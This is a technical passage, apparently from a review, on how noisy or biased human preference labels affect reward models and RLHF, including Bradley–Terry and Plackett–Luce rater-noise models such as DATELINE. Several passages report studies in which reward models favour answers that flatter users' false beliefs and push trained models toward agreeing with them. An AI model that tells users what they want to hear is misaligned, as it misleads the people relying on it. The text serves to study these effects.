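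If a new answer addresses one more part than its rival but has two more errors, its true margin is 1 − 2 = −1, but the model gives it 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The model ranks the worse answer higher, even though the majority was right in both kinds of training comparison and no rater has seen the new pair. If raters also reversed 30% of their choices about parts, both weights would be 0.37 and the model would rank the two answers correctly. Adding noise improves the ranking in this case because the difference between the two flip rates causes the distortion.

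More data would make the estimated penalty more precise but would not correct it. The standard error is 0.20 with 100 comparisons that differ by one error and 0.02 with 10,000, but in both cases the estimates centre on about 0.37. Random variation averages out with more comparisons, but the 30% flip rate does not, because it is part of the distribution that the model is learning.

Random variation does matter on leaderboards. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a developer can raise its chance of coming first by submitting several identical copies of a language model, even if every voter follows the Bradley–Terry model. Each copy receives its own votes, so one may rank above the others by chance. With unlimited votes, the copies would all have the same score and the advantage would disappear.

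A bias toward agreeable answers persists however many comparisons are collected. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons with no restriction on its form. For prompts in which the user states a false belief, the paper compares answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing them over correcting answers is positive.

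An average of log-odds can differ in sign from the majority preference. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, raters usually prefer the agreeing answer, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

A network can also easily detect length and agreeableness in any answer. If it learns from everyday questions that longer answers win, it may also give higher scores to longer medical advice or proofs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that even unlimited preference data may not separate such a feature from quality.

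### How much accuracy do reward models lose?

Random flips mainly increase the amount of data developers need. A flip rate of ε multiplies the signal in each comparison by 1 − 2ε, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that factor. For small margins, 30% flips therefore require about 6 times as many comparisons, and 40% flips about 25 times as many.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this form for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They assume that the prompts' embeddings form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. For well-separated clusters, the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong stays close to zero as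 long as the flip rate is below

½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. With enough data, the model can therefore tolerate flip rates close to one half. For loosely concentrated or poorly separated clusters, the data needed grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms.

In one test of label noise, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on statements that express or reject a particular attitude, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. One dataset was about wanting to remove safety precautions, and the other was about willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate. The average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 5.1 apart in the safety dataset and 18.3 apart in the acausal trade dataset. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on the acausal trade dataset stayed high until much higher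 flip rates, while accuracy on the safety dataset soon began to fall in a nearly straight line. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and was also more robust to flipped labels.

Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each comparison has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. This is doubtful if the rates depend on the features. If raters reverse 60% of the labels in one cluster and none in the other, the average flip rate is 30%, but most labels in the first cluster are wrong. The example with A, B and C shows that a ranking can be wrong even when the average rate is only 13% and every individual rate is below one half.

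Results for reward models also show accuracy declining gradually as random noise increases. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the peak accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model fell steadily with 10% and 20% noise and dropped to chance at 50%, where the labels contain no information. *PaTaRM*'s proposed method kept much more of its accuracy at 50%. If the flips were independent of the answers, that accuracy can't have come from the labels and probably came from the underlying language model's earlier training.

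Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of label corruption. Their reward model learns from seven-level ratings, which run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). It learns thresholds that divide the range of possible margins into these levels. They trained it on HelpSteer2 after replacing some ratings with random ones or shifting them by one level, up or down with equal probability. They then measured how often it scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known winners:

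| Ratings changed | Random replacement | One-level shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing half the ratings with random ones reverses only about 21% of the winners, because a random rating favours the wrong answer three times out of seven and is a tie one time out of seven. At this level of noise, the model's overall accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy on safety questions fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.4% to 61.9%. But reasoning accuracy was higher, at 72.4%, when 75% of the ratings were random, so the results for single categories are erratic.

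The one-level shifts go up and down equally often, so they favour neither answer on average. They also never reverse a winner, since at most they turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but their experiment doesn't test this. Shifting the ratings toward the longer answer each time would have tested a systematic bias.

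Luo and colleagues' experiment with altered preference probabilities, described earlier, also measured the effect of labels unrelated to quality. None of these experiments shows how accuracy changes when human errors depend on the answers.

### From noisy scores to trained policies

A policy is a system that chooses actions, such as a language model choosing its next token or a program controlling a robot. When developers train a policy on learned scores, they select for whatever behavior scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

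In RLHF, noise in the scores can have a large effect on the language model's answers. According to the formula for the best possible model in the first section, training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(margin/β). In the length example, the longer answer's true margin is −0.5. With β = 0.1, training on the true scores would make the longer answer 148 times less likely relative to the shorter one. Symmetric 30% flips reduce that factor to 7, while the 30% preference for length makes the longer answer 13 times *more* likely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also traces how a systematic shift in raters' choices changes the Bradley–Terry fit and, through it, the odds of the model's answers.

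Symmetric flips make the policy move less than it should, and developers can partly offset this by lowering β. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The correction isn't exact because large margins shrink more than small ones. By contrast, no value of β would make the biased policy prefer the better answer.

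*Scaling with noisy labels.* Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a policy gains from more comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, the answer with the higher true score always won. In the other, they drew the winner from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

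They then used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. At the best number of candidates, the gain in true score grew roughly in proportion to √log M plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, as √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, a curve based on log M fitted equally well.

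Their theory gives a reason why the two cases look alike. The upper bound on the gain is

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound is the same with and without noise. It suggests that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimizing harder than the data support exploits errors in the reward model. But the study doesn't show that noise is harmless, since each fitted curve has its own constant and slope. The noise is also exactly the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model expects, which leaves the true scores as the best fit.

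*Feature-dependent noise.* In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the label errors depend on the items. The policies controlled simulated robots, and a program that knew the true reward compared pairs of short movement clips. The researchers reversed 10% to 40% of the program's labels in several ways and trained with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that contradict the reward model's predictions. The table gives the average final reward over five runs for uniform flips and two of the other types. In "similar clips", labels were reversed more often for pairs with similar movements. In "uncertain pairs", labels were reversed for the pairs to which the current reward model gave the closest scores.

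| Robot and type of noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| HalfCheetah, uncertain pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker, uncertain pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Quadruped, uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
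| Quadruped, similar clips | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| Quadruped, uncertain pairs | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

The same flip rate can have different effects depending on which labels are flipped. With 40% of labels reversed, the HalfCheetah agent still learned something under uniform noise but almost nothing when the errors fell on uncertain pairs. The Walker agent did better with errors on similar clips than with uniform errors at the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips have similar rewards, so reversing their labels does little harm. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

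The uncertain-pairs noise is also harsher than its overall rate suggests. It flips every label on the pairs the reward model can't yet order and leaves all other labels correct. The order-preservation argument doesn't apply to the selected pairs because their flip rate is 100%.

Across the three robots, feature-dependent noise led to a lower reward than uniform noise in 83% of the comparisons at a 10% noise rate. RIME, which tries to detect and filter out wrong labels, also worked poorly. It was not the best of the four methods in 94% of the HalfCheetah conditions, 63% of the Walker conditions and 56% of the Quadruped conditions, even though the other three don't try to detect wrong labels.

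Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as raters, whose errors follow a more natural pattern. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the smallest model gave the wrong label 45.8% of the time, mostly on similar images. The policy reached a reward of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. But a larger model with 7% errors led to a reward of −158, much worse than the −22 for uniform flips. The larger models had only one run each, so this reversal is weak evidence. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, none of the policies succeeded.

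*Errors near ties.* *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains policies directly on comparisons between attempts at a task, without a reward model. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the final reward was 262 with clean labels. Flipping about 25% of the labels independently reduced it to 70, with large differences between runs. At a similar flip rate, the final reward was 258 when the errors fell on near-ties and 250 when they favored the attempt presented first.

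Yu proves that near-tie errors preserve the direction of the average update if the flip rate stays below one half and does not rise as the difference between attempts grows. Clear comparisons then keep almost their full weight. This condition is milder than the one in the robot experiments, where the reward model's uncertainty determined which labels to reverse. Independent 25% flips also preserve the direction but halve the size of the average update. With an added component that predicts comparison results from the two situations alone, the policy reached 259 despite those flips. The labels therefore still contained enough information about the order, and the collapse to 70 came from noisy training.

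*Agreement with false beliefs.* Shapira and colleagues looked for the effects of directional bias in existing reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either made a mistaken suggestion or challenged the language model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

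They then selected the highest-scoring of N answers from an ordinary language model. As N increased, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher on average, and fell on the others. The researchers didn't examine the human comparisons behind the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show where the models' preferences came from.

The bias has little effect if the language model almost never agrees with the mistake before RLHF. This is because, in the same formula, the change in the share of agreeing answers to a given prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share before training.

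Penalizing one bias in the scores can create another problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning. For every 100 tokens in an answer, they subtracted a penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The experiment used four runs at each of three penalty settings, but only one language model and one reward model.

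Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use scores on a fixed set of test answers to tell a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the true reward of those answers is known. The two cases differ in the answers the policy produces after training, so developers have to examine those as well.

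## How does the deep Plackett–Luce model account for unreliable raters?

If developers record who supplied each ranking, they can estimate each rater's reliability and give careless raters less influence on the scores. *DATELINE* (Han, 2018), short for "deep Plackett–Luce model with uncertainty measurements", proposed a way to do this while training a neural scoring function. The model uses a network to compute each item's score from its features, and a short list of numbers to describe how each rater tends to err.

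The description of the raters comes from earlier models, which ranked a fixed set of items and gave each one a free score.

### One accuracy per rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items using comparisons by online workers, whose reliability varied widely. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives rater r an accuracy ηᵣ, which is the probability that the rater's label agrees with the preference generated by the Bradley–Terry model. For a margin Δ between items i and j,

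P(r prefers i) = ηᵣ σ(Δ) + (1 − ηᵣ) σ(−Δ).

The model gives each rater r a separate flip rate, 1 − ηᵣ, which is the probability that the rater's label is reversed. Here ηᵣ is the rater's accuracy. If ηᵣ is 1, the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. If ηᵣ is 0.5, the rater is equally likely to pick either item whatever their scores, so the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. A rater with ηᵣ near 0 usually picks the wrong item, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the model uses their labels in reverse.

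Chen, Bennett and colleagues fitted the scores and the accuracies in turn, holding one fixed while adjusting the other. They tested this on 100 simulated items and 400 pairs, with ten raters judging each pair. The table gives the share of all item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Average accuracy of raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, first assuming perfect raters | Crowd-BT, first testing raters on five known pairs |
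|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

In the last row, the two versions of Crowd-BT produced almost exactly opposite rankings. Reversing all the scores and replacing every accuracy ηᵣ with 1 − ηᵣ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine which ranking is right.

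Crowd-BT's gain over Bradley–Terry on real data was small. In 12,728 comparisons, 624 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry. Most of these workers were reliable, and the model estimated that about half were perfect.

### From pairs to rankings

A single accuracy number is enough to describe a rater who compares pairs, but a ranking of three items can be wrong in five ways. Han, Pan and Tsang (2018), in *Robust Plackett-Luce Model for k-ary Crowdsourced Preferences*, group these errors by the number of pairs in the wrong order, which ranges from 0 to 3 for three items. Their model, ROPAL, gives each rater a weight for each possible count. The likelihood of a recorded ranking is the sum of the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all possible true rankings, each multiplied by the rater's weight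 for the number of pairs that the true and recorded rankings order differently.

The probabilities that ROPAL assigns to the six possible rankings don't sum to 1. The paper represents a rater who ranks at random by setting the rater's four numbers, one for each distance, to 1/4. Each ranking then has probability 1/4, for a total of 1.5. The total depends on the rater's numbers but not on the scores, so it distorts the estimates of rater quality but not the best scores for a given set of numbers. Dividing each number by how many rankings lie at that distance would fix the problem.

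In *Stagewise learning for noisy k-ary preferences*, Pan, Han and Tsang (2018) instead introduced COUPLE, which models errors separately at each stage of the ranking. Han doesn't cite COUPLE, but DATELINE has the same noise model and replaces the free scores with a neural network.

### The DATELINE likelihood

Han defines the strength of item i as exp(f(xᵢ)), where xᵢ contains the item's features and f is a deep network. The strengths enter the standard Plackett–Luce formula, so f(xᵢ) is the item's score.

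Each rater has an uncertainty vector η¹, …, ηᴷ whose entries sum to 1, where K is the length of the longest ranking in the data. Entry t is the probability that the rater puts their chosen item first when the item they ranked in place t belongs there. An expert has almost all the weight on η¹. An amateur who confuses similar items also has substantial weight on η², and someone who ranks at random has equal entries.

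Take answers A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, and a rater with the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) who records the order B, A, C. The true winner of the first stage could be B, A or C, which the rater placed first, second and third. The model weights each possibility by the matching entry:

0.7 × 0.245 + 0.2 × 0.665 + 0.1 × 0.090 = 0.313.

Two answers remain for the second stage, so only the first two entries apply. They add up to 0.9, and dividing by this total gives 0.778 and 0.222. This is the renormalization step. The rater placed A ahead of C, so the second factor is

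0.778 × 0.881 + 0.222 × 0.119 = 0.712.

The likelihood of the whole ranking is 0.313 × 0.712 = 0.223. For a ranking of k items, the general formula is

P(ranking) = Πᵢ Σ_{t≥i} η̄^(t−i+1) p(i, t),

where p(i, t) is the Plackett–Luce probability that the item in recorded place t is the best of those remaining at stage i. The bar marks the renormalized entries. Multiplying over all rankings and raters gives the likelihood of the data.

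Han doesn't specify a training algorithm, but the gradient is simple to derive. In the ordinary Plackett–Luce model, the gradient for a score is the predicted choice minus the observed choice, summed over the stages. DATELINE replaces the observed choice with the probability that each item was the true winner, given the recorded ranking. For the first stage above, these probabilities are 0.547 for B, 0.425 for A and 0.029 for C. The total gradients are much smaller than before:

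| Answer | Gradient, ordinary Plackett–Luce | Gradient, DATELINE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.546 | 0.159 |
| B | −0.755 | −0.302 |
| C | 0.209 | 0.143 |

The network still raises B's score and lowers the other two, but this rater's surprising choice has less influence. Backpropagation then carries these gradients to the weights as usual.

With only two items, the ranking has one real choice and the formula reduces to Crowd-BT, with η² as the flip rate. If the data also include longer rankings, renormalization applies to the pairs too, and the rater in the example would have a flip rate of 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%, on every pair.

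### Why this is not instance-dependent noise

Only the scores depend on the items' features, although Han calls the setting "instance-dependent noisy preferences". The noise depends on the rater and on positions in the rater's own ranking. A rater with a 22% flip rate has the same rate when comparing two short greetings as when comparing two long proofs. DATELINE also can't represent a preference for longer answers, because its flips on a pair are equally likely in both directions.

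The vector allows the true winner to be in second place more often than in third, which fits the idea that amateurs confuse similar items. But its entries are the same whether the top two scores differ by 0.1 or by 5.

A correction based on a rater's average flip rate can make the scores worse. In the earlier example, raters never reversed a choice about parts of the question but reversed 30% of choices about factual errors. If half the comparisons are of each kind, the average flip rate is 15%. Correcting every comparison for 15% flips gives a weight of 1.59 for parts and a penalty of 0.54 for errors, when both should be 1. An answer with one more part and two more errors than another should score 1 lower, but it scores 0.50 higher with this correction and 0.25 higher without it.

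### The ranking probabilities do not sum to 1

A probability model for rankings must divide a total of 1 among the possible orders. Han's paper doesn't check this. The following calculation does so for the same scores and vector:

| Recorded order | First-stage factor | Second-stage factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.524 | 0.628 | 0.329 |
| B, A, C | 0.313 | 0.712 | 0.223 |
| A, C, B | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.189 |
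| C, A, B | 0.221 | 0.628 | 0.139 |
| B, C, A | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.074 |
| C, B, A | 0.178 | 0.372 | 0.066 |

The products sum to 1.02 instead of 1 because the first-stage factor, which should be the probability of choosing an item for first place, depends on how the rater later orders the other items. For A, it is 0.524 if B comes second and 0.508 if C does.

The excess is 2% here, but it varies with the scores. The total is exactly 1 when all three scores are equal and approaches 1.06 as the margins grow. Maximizing this likelihood therefore slightly rewards spreading the scores apart, regardless of the rankings.

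The error is much larger for a rater who tends to reverse rankings. With the vector (0, 0.01, 0.99) and very large margins between A, B and C, the orders B, C, A and C, B, A each have a "probability" of 0.99.

One fix is to make all the entries after the first equal, as in (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The first-stage factor then doesn't depend on the order of the losers, and the probabilities sum to 1. However, the model no longer assumes that near misses are more common than large errors. Dividing by the total over all possible orders would keep that assumption, but for seven items that total has 5,040 terms.

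### Correcting for flips makes the loss non-convex

With two items the probabilities do sum to 1, but the flip correction changes the shape of the loss. If ε is the flip rate and Δ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner, the loss is

L = −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)).

The table compares it with the ordinary loss:

| Margin Δ | Ordinary loss | Loss with 10% flips | Size of gradient with 10% flips |
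|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The corrected loss isn't convex, because its value at −4 (2.17) is higher than the average of its values at −5 and −3 (2.12).

Setting the second derivative to zero shows that the loss is convex only for margins above ½ log(ε / (1 − ε)), where ε is the flip rate. At a 10% flip rate, this threshold is −1.10, so the loss is convex only where the scores give the recorded winner at least a 25% chance of winning before any flips. At a 30% flip rate, the threshold rises to −0.42, or a 40% chance.

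The flat part of the curve also protects the scores from wrong labels. At a margin of −5, the gradient's size is 0.05 instead of 0.993, because under the model, such an unlikely label is probably a flip. No convex loss can do this, since its gradient can't shrink toward zero as the margin gets worse.

The disadvantage of modeling flips is that the learned weights can depend on where training starts, even if the flip rate is known. Suppose a scoring function has one weight, on the number of parts of a question that an answer addresses. In one comparison, the answers differ by one part and the rater prefers the more complete answer. In another, they differ by ten parts and the rater prefers the less complete one. The ordinary loss leads to a weight of −0.28 from any starting point. With a 10% flip rate, starting at 0 leads to a weight of −0.29 and a total loss of 0.97. Starting at 1 makes the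 weight grow without limit while the loss approaches 2.41, because the model treats the ten-part comparison as a flip and training never reaches the solution with lower loss.

With the ordinary ranking likelihood, the loss is convex in the scores, although a neural network makes it non-convex in the weights. The flip correction makes the loss non-convex in the scores as well.

### What the theorems establish

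Han presents upper and lower bounds on the error in the scores as evidence that DATELINE is robust. Both bounds on the squared error, weighted by how often raters compare the items, are roughly proportional to d/N, where d is the number of items and N is the number of rankings from one rater. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues had proved bounds of the same form for Bradley–Terry and similar models in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Their proof relies on the choice probability being strongly log-concave, meaning that its negative logarithm curves upward by at least some fixed amount.

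Han assumes this property for the Plackett–Luce choice probability and infers that DATELINE's choice probability also has it, because the latter is a linear combination of Plackett–Luce probabilities. But linear combinations do not always preserve the property. For example, the sum of two bell curves placed far apart has two peaks and is not log-concave, although each curve is. The DATELINE loss with 10% flips is also a counterexample, so the proof of the upper bound fails.

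Limiting the scores could make the argument valid for pairs. With 10% of comparisons flipped, the loss is strongly convex if every margin stays within a range slightly narrower than −1.10 to 1.10, which corresponds to win probabilities between 25% and 75%. Shah and colleagues limit the size of the scores and prove that the worst-case error would otherwise be infinite, but Han states no such limit.

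The theorems also assume that the rater's vector is "estimated correctly", so the bounds leave out estimation error, even though estimating the vector is the main difficulty that DATELINE is supposed to solve. The bounds also use one rater's rankings at a time, so they don't show what the model gains by combining raters.

The bounds also don't show any benefit from the neural network, because they apply to d freely varying scores and don't use the items' features. If every answer appears in only one comparison, N = 10,000 comparisons involve d = 20,000 answers, and d/N stays at 2 however many pairs developers collect. A bound that reflected the shared features would have to apply to the scoring function itself, like the guarantees of Luo and colleagues described earlier.

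Another problem is that the theorems are stated for the strengths exp(f(x)), but their proof relies on the ranking probabilities staying the same when a constant is added to all the strengths. That is true only of the scores f(x). For example, adding 1 to the strengths 7.39, 2.72 and 1 lowers A's chance of coming first from 0.665 to 0.595.

A small lower bound on the error of DATELINE's estimates doesn't show that the error is small, because a lower bound only rules out errors smaller than itself. Han nevertheless reads the bound as showing that the estimates are close to the true scores when the rater is an expert, since the bound is then small. For rankings of three items, the lower bound for someone who ranks at random is only three times the bound for an expert. But random rankings contain no information about the scores, so collecting more of them can't reduce the error.

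### Evidence and remaining uses

Han reports no experiments and leaves them to future work. The closest evidence comes from COUPLE, which has the same noise model with free scores. Pan, Han and Tsang collected 3,074 rankings from 41 online workers, who ordered photographs of a child's face from happy to angry, three at a time. Seven other people agreed on a reference order for all 18 photographs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly, first with all the workers and then without the six that COUPLE rated least reliable:

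| Method | All workers | Six workers removed |
|---|---|---|
| COUPLE | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Crowd-BT, rankings split into pairs | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, rankings split into pairs | 88.2% | 92.1% |

COUPLE did best on the full data, but 18 photographs form only 153 pairs, so its lead over Crowd-BT amounts to about three pairs. After the six workers were removed, the plain Plackett–Luce model did slightly better than COUPLE. Crowd-BT had identified the same six using a single accuracy for each worker. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from finding a few unreliable people, which didn't require a vector for each worker. COUPLE and Crowd-BT also started with ten rankings per worker with known correct answers.

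COUPLE had a similar advantage when students ranked each other's work and teaching assistants supplied the reference grades. It ordered 81.1% of poster pairs correctly, compared with 78.0% for Crowd-BT and 77.7% for Plackett–Luce. For final reports, the figures were 78.7%, 77.8% and 76.7%. Differences of this size can come from how researchers implement a method. Bradley–Terry scored only 84.4% in the ROPAL experiments, which used the same photographs and number of rankings.

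None of these experiments used a neural scoring function, so DATELINE's combination of the two parts remains untested. If each item has its own free score, a rater's reliability can be estimated only if other raters judge some of the same items. A shared scoring function can learn from other raters' rankings to predict the outcome of a new pair, so even someone who has rated only unique pairs can be judged against its predictions. This makes the combination especially useful for reward-model data, where most answers appear in only one comparison.

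Training such a model is also easier than it seemed in 2018. Pan, Han and Tsang rejected gradient methods partly because each entry of the vector must stay between 0 and 1, and developed a Bayesian algorithm instead. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding that uses pairwise human judgments, meets the same constraint by passing an unrestricted number through the logistic function. Applying the Plackett–Luce formula to K unrestricted numbers would meet it for a whole vector.

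### Later models with several raters

Crowd-BT's single accuracy per rater is still in use. *E$^3$mo-Bench* estimates a separate accuracy for each rater on each emotional dimension, so a rater can be reliable on one dimension and unreliable on another. It starts by assuming that raters are right about 83% of the time on average, which favours the ranking that agrees with most raters over the reverse ranking. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also combines Bradley–Terry with rater quality, and gives exact formulas for each fitting step.

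Other models replace the flip rate with a factor αᵣ that multiplies the margin, so that the rater prefers the first item with probability σ(αᵣΔ). *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) develops this approach for raters whose perceptions have different amounts of random error. A 10% flip rate and a factor of 0.78 both give a win probability of about 68% at a margin of 1, but the predictions differ for easier pairs. At a margin of 5, the flip model gives 89% and the scaling model 98%. The flip model suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button, while the scaling model suits those who have trouble seeing small differences.

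If the rater's factor is known, the scaled loss stays convex in the scores. But it protects less against occasional mistakes, because a wrong label on an easy pair still produces nearly the largest gradient the factor allows.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) combine the scaling model with a neural reward function for training simulated robots. Each rater's factor can be positive, near zero or negative, and a negative factor reverses the rater's labels. The factor rises if the rater's labels agree with the current reward function and falls if they contradict it. The method needs no repeated judgments of the same pair, because all the raters share one reward function.

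On four control tasks, the model led to better policies than three alternatives, including the label-filtering method RIME. But reversing both the reward function and every rater's factor leaves the likelihood unchanged, as in Crowd-BT, and a policy trained on a reversed reward would learn the opposite of the intended behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues therefore require reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones. When this condition held, the method found the right direction for the reward in about 99% of synthetic tests.

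For language models, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each rater with the probability of each label given each true preference, including a tie, so it can represent raters who call too many ties. The method alternates between inferring the true preferences and updating the tables, then drops the comparisons it infers to be ties. According to the paper, the reliability scores don't penalize raters who happened to receive ambiguous comparisons. This is doubtful, because when the model gives two answers equal probability, the update counts the rater's choice as half right and half wrong, which lowers even a careful rater's score.

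*PEBS* (2026) accounts for differences in how raters use the rating scale. It estimates a calibration for each rater and shrinks it toward the group's average, which prevents extreme estimates for raters who provided few labels. The paper argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not match any real rater.

Most of these models still describe each rater by values that are the same for every item. Hosseini and colleagues cite two exceptions. One lets a rater's expertise vary with the situation, and the other, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates the reliability of each comparison from the rater's identity, other raters' labels for the same pair and the current reward predictions. Both come closer to modeling instance-dependent noise than DATELINE does.

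## Can comparisons alone tell a mistaken label from a close call?

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 82% of a very large number of comparisons. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and never make mistakes produce this result if A's win probability is 0.82. Raters who reverse 10% of their labels produce the same 82% if the win probability is 0.90, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82. The margin is 1.52 in the first case and 2.20 in the second.

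Many other combinations fit too. If q is the recorded win rate and ε the flip rate, the underlying win probability is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.82, the flip rate could be anything from 0 to 18%. If it is 18%, A would win every comparison if raters made no mistakes. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of q more precise, cutting its standard error from 3.8 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.38 with 10,000, but hardly changes the range of possible flip rates.

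Asking the same rater twice measures the flip rate only if the rater's preference stays the same. If raters form a new preference each time, the two labels match 70.5% of the time under both explanations. If they form it once, the labels always match without flips and match 82% of the time when 10% of them are flipped.

### Soft labels and majority labels

When several raters judge a pair, developers can train on a soft label or on the majority's choice. If three of four raters prefer A, the soft label is 0.75 and the loss for this pair is lowest at a margin of 1.10. With the majority label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Because the loss is linear in the label, the loss for a soft label of 0.75 equals the average of the losses for the four separate labels. The soft label preserves the recorded win rate, but developers still can't tell from it how much of the disagreement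 comes from mistakes.

Majority voting makes the better of two answers win more often, which helps a model learn their order, but the learned margin then depends on the number of raters. At a true margin of 1 and with no flips, A wins a vote among three raters 82.2% of the time, so a model trained on many such votes learns a margin of 1.53. With five raters, it learns 1.95. If there are three raters and each flips 10% of labels, it learns 1.18.

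In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models both ways. The table gives results for the MultiPref dataset and three sizes of Llama model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

| Model size | RewardBench accuracy, soft labels | RewardBench accuracy, majority labels | PPE-P Brier score, soft labels | PPE-P Brier score, majority labels |
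|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |

Majority labels led to overconfident predictions on PPE-P at every size, but they gave higher accuracy on RewardBench for the two smaller models. They weren't always worse on calibration either, since they had the better Brier score on PPE-P (0.235 against 0.248) with HelpSteer2 and the largest model.

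### What a third item reveals

Bradley–Terry margins add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. A constant flip rate breaks this rule, because it shrinks large margins more than small ones:

| Comparison | True margin | Recorded win rate with 10% flips | Margin that fits the recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.685 | 0.776 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.685 | 0.776 |
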